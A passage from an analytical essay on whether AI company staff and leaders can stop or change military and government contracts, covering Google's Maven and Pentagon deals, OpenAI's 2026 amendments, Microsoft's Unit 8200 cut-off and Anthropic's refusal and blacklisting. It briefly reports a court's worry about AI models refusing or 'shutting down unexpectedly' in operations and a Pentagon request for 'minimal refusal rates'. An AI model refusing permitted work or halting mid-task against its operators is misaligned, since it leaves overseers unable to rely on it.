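The chief executive can also make members of such a group less reliable by paying some of them to stay. Turner imagined Pichai offering the more senior members $15 million each. If a few accepted, the others would doubt one another, and anyone who thought the group was about to collapse would have little reason to give up their job for it. Paying three people would cost $45 million, less than a quarter of the Pentagon contract's ceiling. Google was already using money this way to fend off competitors, and had given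 some researchers special stock options that they could cash in sooner than usual.

This is why the "coalition" Turner planned depended on one person, Dean. He was probably too rich for a bonus to change his mind, and his threat would be serious even if nobody else held firm. The senior employees who had promised to back him were there mainly so that he would not feel alone. But the plan would fail if Dean refused, and he evidently did not do what Turner had hoped.

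But Turner may have been too pessimistic about groups. The 11% figure applies only if the plan needs everyone. If seven of the ten would be enough to frighten the company, and the other assumptions stay the same, the plan succeeds 88% of the time. People also influence one another. Seeing a colleague sign a letter may make others braver, though seeing one take a bonus may make them give up.

### Ilya Sutskever and the OpenAI staff

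The most successful threat to resign at a frontier AI company was made by a very large group of OpenAI employees, who defeated the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. He was one of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He had more power than Dean ever had at Google because he could vote on who ran the company. He was also one of the most admired researchers in the field.

Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Altman returned, Sutskever lost his board seat, and he left the company in May 2024. In 2025 testimony for a lawsuit, he said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

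Both p and L were very large. Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone who wanted to leave, so the threat was easy to believe, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff. Employees also had a financial reason to sign, because a planned sale of their shares was at risk. They could see colleagues signing, and the letter would have worked even if a hundred of them had changed their minds.

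Staff who oppose a military contract have few of these advantages. They are usually a minority, and the contract makes their employer slightly richer. The staff who signed the April letter to Pichai did not threaten to resign en masse, and they had no shared offer from another company. Still, Sutskever's experience at OpenAI shows that a chief scientist's reputation gives them little leverage if most of the staff disagree with them. Dean might have had more support among DeepMind's researchers than Sutskever had at OpenAI, but 250 signatures from one part of Google do not show what the rest of the company thought.

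### Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun

Fei-Fei Li was chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud during Project Maven, so she worked much closer to sales than Dean did. In September 2017 she emailed colleagues about how to present the new contract, and the emails leaked to the press the following year. She wrote, "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI." She warned that journalists would seize on the idea of Google building AI weapons and suggested publicising the contract as ordinary cloud computing.

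The emails show that Li saw the danger months before the staff protests and that her colleagues consulted her, but not that she opposed the contract. When The New York Times published them in May 2018, she said that working on any project she thought would weaponise AI was deeply against her principles. She may not have thought of Maven as such a project, since Google described its part as analysing images from drones. She may also have objected in other emails. On the public record, though, she used her influence to protect Google's image, and the leak probably added more to the pressure on Google than she did. She returned to Stanford University later that year.

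Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta, left even less of a record. Meta lets others download and use its Llama models. Its rules prohibited military uses, but in November 2024 it made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. LeCun had signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and had been a prominent supporter of releasing Llama openly. He does not seem to have taken a clear public position on the military exception, so the case cannot be counted as either a failed objection or an endorsement.

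LeCun had limited influence over Llama because a separate product group had taken over its development. In 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work under a newly hired chief AI officer, and LeCun left around the end of the year to found a company. His prestige outside Meta was as high as ever, but it gave him little leverage inside the company once its priorities had changed. A chief scientist's threat to resign is probably more effective while the company still depends on their work.

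### Do the contract's weak terms show that Dean made no threat?

Turner infers from the lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave. But in the model, a chief executive who fully believes such a threat may still refuse it if R is large enough. If L and R are both $20 billion, Google would have signed the same contract even if Dean had sincerely threatened to leave.

How much we can learn from the weak terms therefore depends on how often such a threat would have failed. Suppose we thought, before seeing the contract, that there was a 30% chance Dean had threatened to leave. Suppose too that Google had a 95% chance of signing without binding limits if he made no threat, but only a 40% chance if he did. Learning that the contract has no such limits should then lower the chance of a threat to about 15%. If the 40% were 80% instead, the chance of a threat would fall only to about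 27%, and we would learn almost nothing from the contract.

The 40% figure seems more realistic if Dean would have settled for a small improvement. Pichai could have offered him something like OpenAI's control over its safety mechanisms, which the Pentagon had apparently accepted before. But if Dean had demanded that Google reject "all lawful use" terms, Pichai might well have refused. The contract is also secret, so a threat could have won a concession that reporters never learned about. The statement that Gemini "should not" be used for surveillance and autonomous weapons might also have been a feeble attempt to satisfy someone.

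Turner also relied on the fact that Dean was still at Google when Turner published his essay in July. Dean's departure three weeks later weakens that part of the argument, because someone whose threat had failed in April might easily need three months to leave and set up a company with three colleagues. But the way Dean left suggests that he was not resigning over the contract. If he had been, he would have had a strong reason to say so, since it would have made executives take the next such threat more seriously. He did not say so, and SiliconANGLE reported that Pichai said they were parting on good terms.

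Turner is therefore probably right that Dean made no explicit threat, though the main evidence for this is how Dean left rather than what the contract says. Turner's claim that Dean could have stopped the deal is weaker, because that depends on how much Pichai feared the Pentagon, and Dean could do very little about that.

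## When have chief executives dropped or changed a deal that staff opposed?

Jeff Dean did not stop Google's Pentagon deal, but company leaders made narrow concessions after other staff protests at Google in 2018, Microsoft in 2025 and OpenAI in March 2026. All three companies kept working for governments. In other cases leaders refused to make concessions, and in 2024 Google dismissed dozens of protesters.

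### Project Maven

Google won its part of Project Maven in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. Most employees learned of it in March 2018, when Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract. In April about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to end the work because "Google should not be in the business of war". At least a dozen resigned, and the Arms Control Association reports that more than 1,000 academics signed a second petition.

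On 1 June 2018, about three months after the first press reports, Google Cloud's head, Diane Greene, told her staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract. Her division had been trying hard to win military customers. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), she said that the backlash had been bad for the company. Executives rarely admit this so plainly, and her admission makes Maven the best evidence that staff can end a contract.

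The Maven contract was easier for Google to drop because it was due to expire anyway. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) quotes Greene telling staff that it had always been an 18-month contract. Google kept working on Maven for another nine months, until March 2019.

Google also gave up little existing revenue. Executives had told staff that Maven was worth only $9 million, although The Intercept (2018) reported that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year. They did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts, and Greene's division was still pursuing the much larger JEDI contract.

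The work continued after Google's contract ended. Shortly before it ended, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice-president for global affairs, emailed staff that another company would take over and would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new company, according to The Intercept (2019). The Pentagon also kept using Google's algorithms, which a different company now maintained. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, explains that this ended only in early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped its Maven work.

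Palantir, a data analytics company, later built Maven's main software platform. The ceiling on its contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, the platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets. The protesters got Google out of Maven but did not stop the programme, which became far more important than most of them could have known.

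Google's resistance may have slowed Maven. One member of the Maven team blamed it for a delay in putting AI on drone cameras, and argued that without the delay, ten civilians whom a US drone killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived. That claim is hard to check. Kraus also reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store vast numbers of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled" some of the cloud storage and AI services it supplied to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

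Smith's reason, given in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, was that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and that its standard terms of service forbid that use. He added that the reviewers had not looked at any of the ministry's data, because Microsoft protects its customers' privacy. They had searched Microsoft's own records, including financial statements and emails, and found evidence that supported parts of the article, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

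Staff had been protesting for much longer than 50 days. TechYes' *Microsoft block israeli military cloud ai services palestine protests* reports that members of the group No Azure for Apartheid held a sit-in in Smith's office less than a month before the decision. The New Arab reports that a dozen employees had lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests.

The article seems to have been the more immediate cause. Microsoft opened its review nine days after the article was published and before the sit-in. In May 2025 the company had said it found no evidence that Israel had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, and *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, by the Quaker campaign group AFSC, calls the September decision a reversal. But staff may have contributed to the article. Smith wrote that The Guardian had relied "in part" on sources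 outside Microsoft, which suggests that others were inside it. Employees may achieve more by giving a journalist evidence of how a customer uses a product than by occupying an office, though at considerable legal risk.

Microsoft could act mid-contract because the customer appeared to have broken its terms. Under an "all lawful use" clause, Microsoft would have had to show that the surveillance was illegal, which is much harder. It also relied on outsiders to learn what the customer was doing, and outsiders are less likely to find out what happens on a classified network.

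The decision had a limited effect. Hossam Nasr, a protest organiser, said that the "vast majority" of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military remained intact, and Smith confirmed that the company would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel. Unit 8200 appears to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, long before Microsoft cut it off. Intelligence sources told the Guardian, in a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups published a letter asking Microsoft to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli government.

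### OpenAI's three days

OpenAI's leaders gave way fastest. On the afternoon of Friday 27 February 2026, just after Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Sam Altman told an all-staff meeting that a deal with the Pentagon was emerging. He said that OpenAI would keep control of its technical safeguards and that the government was willing to put the company's red lines into the contract (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). He announced the deal on X a few hours later, so staff had no realistic chance to object before it was done.

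OpenAI staff objected to the Pentagon deal after it was made. Many had already signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and some criticised the deal under their own names. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted that he did not think "this deal was worth it". By Monday 2 March, Altman had asked the Pentagon's Emil Michael to rework the contract. He told staff that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI published two additional clauses the same day. The two sides had agreed on the wording but had not yet formally signed the clauses, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

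Customers were also angry. On Saturday 28 February, US users uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before, according to the analytics company Sensor Tower (2026), and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store. Because staff and customers reacted over the same weekend, it is impossible to tell which worried Altman more. TechRadar reports a third reason from Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who said it had become clear over the weekend that the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered".

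OpenAI was also in an unusually strong position to ask for changes. The Pentagon had just begun to remove the only frontier model in use on its classified networks and needed a replacement. The Pentagon could also present the new wording as proof that it had never wanted mass surveillance, as one official did to Axios. When Google was negotiating two months later, the Pentagon had other suppliers.

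The best-known resignation came too late to have caused the changes. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics and consumer hardware at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March, five days after the company published the new clauses. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to The Next Web (2026). Her main complaint, which a better clause could not resolve, was about governance. She thought OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its guardrails, as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026) reports.

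### What the amendments changed

The original contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The published extracts prohibited using them for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with existing law. This prohibition did not clearly cover the location records, browsing histories and financial data that agencies can buy from brokers.

Under the first new clause, OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". In the second, the Pentagon says it understands this to rule out deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including any that uses commercially acquired personal data. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon has also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the service without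 a new agreement.

The new wording on surveillance was a real gain, since Anthropic had reportedly sought similar guarantees and its talks had collapsed partly over them. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, calling the wording "a significant improvement" on surveillance. Bullock also pointed out that it did nothing about autonomous weapons.

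How much the clauses prohibit depends on a few words. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, a surveillance-law specialist's analysis, identifies two main difficulties:

- **"Intentionally" and "deliberate":** When US agencies collect data in bulk, they usually describe any information about Americans as incidental. The US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the military acquired the movements of almost a million Americans, arguably without intending to.
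- **"Surveillance":** The government has long maintained that this word covers only the collection of data. On that reading, an analyst who asks an AI model to search data the Pentagon already holds is not conducting surveillance. The clause also mentions "tracking" and "monitoring", which might cover such a search, but the laws it cites do not generally define those words.

The NSA exclusion is useful, but it has gaps too. An intelligence agency might ask another part of the Pentagon to run a query for it, or its staff might use the system while serving in a joint task force.

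The weapons clause did not change. It stops the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on testing autonomous systems but no date in the sentence about human control. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that under contract law, a reference to the law does not usually mean the law as it stood at signing.

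OpenAI relies more on its technical control than on these clauses. It says it runs the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, keeps security-cleared staff involved and can check for itself whether the Pentagon crosses a red line. If so, it has practical power that Google appears to lack. OpenAI also says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". That claim is too confident, because a federal supplier usually needs an express right to terminate, and the published extracts do not include one.

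In September 2026 new documents raised doubts about the safeguards. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a contract document under which OpenAI would test and refine "mission models" with "minimal refusal rates". A separate page, which both sides had signed on 6 February, three weeks before the deal that staff protested against, indicated that OpenAI had accepted this version of the contract.

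OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase and that the document was an early draft. The Pentagon says that no "active" contract with OpenAI contains the phrase, which is a narrower denial. There are reasons to doubt both statements. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, no page was marked as a draft, and a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. But agencies do release the wrong files by mistake, and the lawyer later said that this was not the final version. The Pentagon wanted such a model, but there is no proof that OpenAI agreed to supply one. In the contract of 27 February, the section with the same heading is blacked out.

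The staff pressed OpenAI about surveillance because that was the wording they could see, which matters for judging what they achieved. A clause on how often the model refuses requests could affect how the model is used at least as much, but hardly any of them could have known to ask about it. Some staff and outside analysts wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract, which OpenAI has still not published, and advise employees.

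On 3 March, the day after the amendments, Altman told staff at another meeting that the government would make the operational decisions. Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) reports him saying that employees might approve of one military strike and disapprove of another, but "you don't get to weigh in on that". Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* reports that he also warned that xAI might tell the Pentagon "we'll do whatever you want". He was willing to renegotiate the deal's wording, but not to let staff decide whether OpenAI should work for the military.

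### When leaders held firm

Staff have opposed Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud contract with Google and Amazon, for longer than any of these other deals. In an anonymous letter to The Guardian in October 2021, more than 90 Google employees and 300 Amazon employees called on their companies to leave the project. On 16 April 2024 Google staff held sit-ins in New York and in Thomas Kurian's office in California, and police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all according to the organisers. Google said the fired employees had disrupted their colleagues' work. Pichai told staff that the office was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

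Google has kept the Nimbus contract, which it says is not aimed at classified or military work related to weapons or intelligence. But The Guardian and its partners reported in October 2025 that Google and Amazon had agreed not to cut off Israeli government users, even if those users broke the companies' terms of service. If that is accurate, Google could not lawfully have done what Microsoft did a month earlier. The digital rights group EFF wrote to both companies about their human rights commitments, and neither gave a substantive answer.

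Microsoft refused in 2019 when staff demanded that it cancel the Army headset contract. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said within days that the company would not withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies.

Leaders can hold firm over money from investors as well as customers. In a July 2025 memo that Wired published, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought the region had $100 billion or more of capital and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wrote that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He said Anthropic would accept purely financial stakes and avoid giving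 the investors influence. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a funding round that September.

This case is weaker evidence than the others because there was no public petition to show how many employees objected. But it does show that Amodei, who later defied the Pentagon over two red lines, could set aside a moral objection when he thought the company's position depended on it. He was also unusually open in telling staff about the drawbacks before the investment.

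### What separates the cases

The table includes Google's 2026 Pentagon deal for comparison.

| Case | What staff did | What leaders did | Money involved | Easiest way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signatures; at least 12 resignations | Announced after three months that they would not renew | $9 million, with hopes of $250 million a year | Contract about to expire |
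| Microsoft, Army headsets, 2019 | Open letter | Refused within days | $480 million | None obvious |
| Google, Nimbus, 2021–2024 | Letters and sit-ins | Kept the contract; fired about 50 people | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | Reportedly barred from withdrawing service |
| Anthropic, Gulf money, 2025 | No public campaign | Went ahead and explained why | Potentially billions | Decline the money |
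| Microsoft, Unit 8200, 2025 | Protests and a sit-in | Cut some services after 50 days | Undisclosed; a small part of the Israeli contract | Apparent breach of its terms |
| OpenAI, Pentagon, 2026 | Open letters and public criticism | Changed the wording after three days | Up to $200 million | Pentagon willing to amend |
| Google, Pentagon, 2026 | Petitions with about 250 and over 600 signatures | Signed | Up to $200 million under the 2025 contract | Refuse to sign |

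What the leaders had to give up fits the outcomes better than the amount of money does. The amount explains little by itself, because OpenAI and Google had Pentagon contracts with the same ceiling. Google let a small contract lapse, Microsoft lost part of one customer's business and OpenAI lost nothing. But if Google had left Nimbus, it could have lost a major customer and faced a claim for damages. Staff may therefore do better when they ask for something the company can grant with little loss, though such a concession is also likely to be limited.

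Being able to change course without breaking a contract seems to help, but it is not enough. The company could do this in all three successful cases. But Google could also have refused the Pentagon's terms in April 2026 without breaching a contract, and Anthropic had no obligation to take Gulf money.

The press covered every successful case, but it also heavily covered the Nimbus protests, which failed. The Guardian's article on Unit 8200 was more damaging than general criticism because it described a specific use that Microsoft's own terms prohibited. OpenAI exposed itself in a similar way by publishing its red lines next to contract wording that did not fully support them. Google published neither its contract nor an announcement, so its critics had fewer details to criticize. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the staff letter. If secrecy protects deals,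 other companies have a reason to withhold their contracts as Google did.

Rivals' conduct can make a chief executive more or less likely to change course. Anthropic's refusal made OpenAI look bad in February because Altman had said he shared Anthropic's red lines, then took its place within hours. By April several companies had signed, and Google could call its terms standard. But in 2018 Google dropped Maven even though Microsoft and Amazon were eager for the Pentagon's business.

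Seven cases are too few to show which of these factors matters. Suppose someone tests ten yes-or-no factors, each no better than a coin toss. Each has a 1 in 64 chance of sorting all seven cases perfectly, in one direction or the other (2/2^7), and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 15%. The real risk of a false pattern is higher, because anyone who already knows the outcomes can define "easy way out" or "press exposure" so that it fits. The sample is also biased towards public disputes, because nobody outside the company hears about it when a chief executive quietly drops a deal because staff complained in a meeting.

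It is also not always clear whether the chief executive made the decision. Staff addressed the Maven letter to Pichai, but Greene announced the decision. At Microsoft, Smith announced the cut-off, not Nadella. Pichai and Nadella presumably approved, but only Altman visibly changed a deal himself.

### Has staff leverage declined since 2018?

Many people in the industry think so, and the figures from Google support them. The 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter were nearly 5% of Alphabet's workforce of about 85,000. According to the DeepMind researcher, the letter against classified work had about 1,000 signatures by early May 2026, or roughly 0.5% of a workforce of nearly 200,000. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 2026 organisers had days to collect signatures before Google decided, while Maven's opponents had months.

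One explanation is the labour market. Technology companies have cut many jobs since 2022, and Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, says that this has weakened employees and made it harder to organise. She also says that managers now hope AI will replace some engineers. This explanation is plausible for most of Google's staff but much less convincing for the researchers who build Gemini, whom competitors were offering very large sums to leave. It also does not fit Microsoft, which refused its staff in 2019, when engineers could easily find work, and gave way in 2025, when it laid off thousands.

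The fall in signatures may also be due to Google closing many of its internal forums after Maven, which made it harder for staff to find one another. This could explain much of the fall, but it applies mainly to Google. OpenAI is much smaller, and its employees could question Altman at an all-staff meeting.

A third factor is rivals' willingness to sign. If OpenAI, xAI and others accept the Pentagon's terms, a refusal by Google no longer keeps the technology from the military, and executives can tell staff that refusing would achieve nothing. But staff faced the same objection in 2018, and Maven's later history suggests that it was largely correct. Unlike in 2018, by 2026 the government had punished a company for refusing. Nolan reports that Google could now argue that rejecting the terms carried serious legal and business risks.

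Google's ambitions changed too. In 2018 its cloud division was a small business trying to break into government work, and many employees had joined a company that mostly avoided the military. By 2026 Google had dropped its pledge against weapons and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the US armed forces. Executives who have already chosen to do military work have less reason to see a protest as a sign that they misjudged their staff.

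The evidence for a decline in staff leverage comes almost entirely from comparing Google in 2018 with Google in 2026. The factors behind all four explanations changed between those years, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Much of the testimony comes from one former employee and one anonymous researcher. Across the companies in the table, there is no clear trend. Leaders made concessions in one of the two cases before 2020 and in two of the five since. Google's staff have probably lost leverage, but OpenAI's staff and customers got a Pentagon contract changed in three days, eight weeks before Google signed its own.

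## What does refusal cost when the customer is the government?

The leaders who gave way to their staff mostly gave up little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, risked much more than the contract when he refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told him how the government would punish the company. Anthropic estimated that the penalties could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, and in late November the courts still disagreed about whether they were legal.

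### The contract and its two red lines

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

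Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two prohibitions were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping them.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on another of the department's platforms, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon insisted on replacing all the restrictions with "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two red lines. Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another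 supplier.

In a memo of 9 January, Hegseth extended this demand to all the Pentagon's AI contractors and gave them 180 days to accept it, but Anthropic got less time.

One reason may have been the US operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Press reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about how its technology was used in the operation, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the small news site Bot Mutiny's summary of a later ruling. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, but Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working.

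### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's affiliates and all other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

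Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He added that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. His refusal was much narrower than the one Google's staff asked of Sundar Pichai in April, which would have covered all classified work.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it supported all lawful national security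 uses apart from its two exceptions.

Even then, the talks continued. In a four-page memo on 2 March, Michael called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The same day, The Information published a memo in which Amodei had told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater" and that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump. The emails in the court record end that day. The leak may have helped end the talks, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

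### What a supply-chain risk designation can do

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. One law is Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress wrote to protect military computer systems from the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The secretary can exclude a supplier from national security systems, but must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. He cannot use this law to stop civilian agencies from buying the supplier's product or military contractors from doing unrelated business with the supplier.

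The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under it.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the D.C. Circuit's majority |
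| What did the designation do? | Excluded Anthropic from work on national security systems | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| What did the court decide? | Struck it down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld it by 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

On 26 March, Lin froze the Section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Her ruling in August made the freeze permanent. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had broken the Pentagon's rules. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael assessed it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

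The evidence of retaliation is strong. Hegseth announced the designation before the Pentagon had written its reasons, and Michael's memo complained about Anthropic's conduct in the press. The government also conceded that its main technical fear was unfounded, because Anthropic could not reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Lin's ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She had made the same point in March, writing that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" (Fortune, 2026).

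The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives were irrelevant under the 2018 law. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the judges thought the Pentagon could not be expected to use an old version forever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, rather than for its views. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

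A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will work. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sides with the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. However, the Pentagon could have solved this problem by replacing Claude, which Amodei had offered to help it do.

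The majority's reasoning could also apply to other companies, since every frontier AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful" wording, but it says it runs its models for the Pentagon in the cloud with its own safeguards. If so, it could interrupt the service much more easily than Anthropic could. A company that gets the technical control that staff want may therefore give the Pentagon better grounds for a designation if they later disagree. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated too.

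On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former officials supported the request in a brief (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence, because appeals courts rarely rehear cases as a full court.

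### Could the government have forced Anthropic to supply Claude?

A designation punishes a company for refusing, but the government might have been able to override the refusal with the Defense Production Act. The 1950 law lets the president make a company accept contracts needed for national defence and fulfil them before its other orders. Trump used it in 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators. Someone who wilfully disobeys can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

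Under the government's rules for orders made under the act, a supplier may refuse an order if it does not supply the product or if the customer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell Claude for autonomous weapons to anyone and that its usage policy was part of its regular terms. The government could have replied that it wanted the model it already had, with two clauses removed from the contract.

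This reply would have been fairly strong, because the red lines existed only in the contract. Forcing Anthropic to train a new model that refused less would have been harder to justify. The government would have been ordering a product that did not exist, and Anthropic could have claimed that the order compelled its speech.

Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so the courts never had to rule on it. Lin pointed out that the threat contradicted the designation, since a company cannot easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it. But the threat shows that a chief executive's power to refuse a government contract may not be complete under federal law, though it nearly is under company law.

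### What did the refusal cost?

The contract was the most obvious loss. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, about $140 million would have remained when Amodei refused. It is unclear whether or when the contract formally ended. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government told Lin that it had not yet terminated any federal contracts.

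The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026), and Hegseth wrote that it had thrown Anthropic out "forever". The Pentagon planned to finish moving its classified work by October. Civilian agencies can buy from Anthropic again because Lin blocked the government-wide ban, but they don't have to.

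Pressure on other customers was potentially much more expensive. On 5 March, Amodei tried to reassure them in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), writing that the designation plainly covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. But more than 100 business customers contacted the company in fear or confusion, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which had nothing to do with the military.

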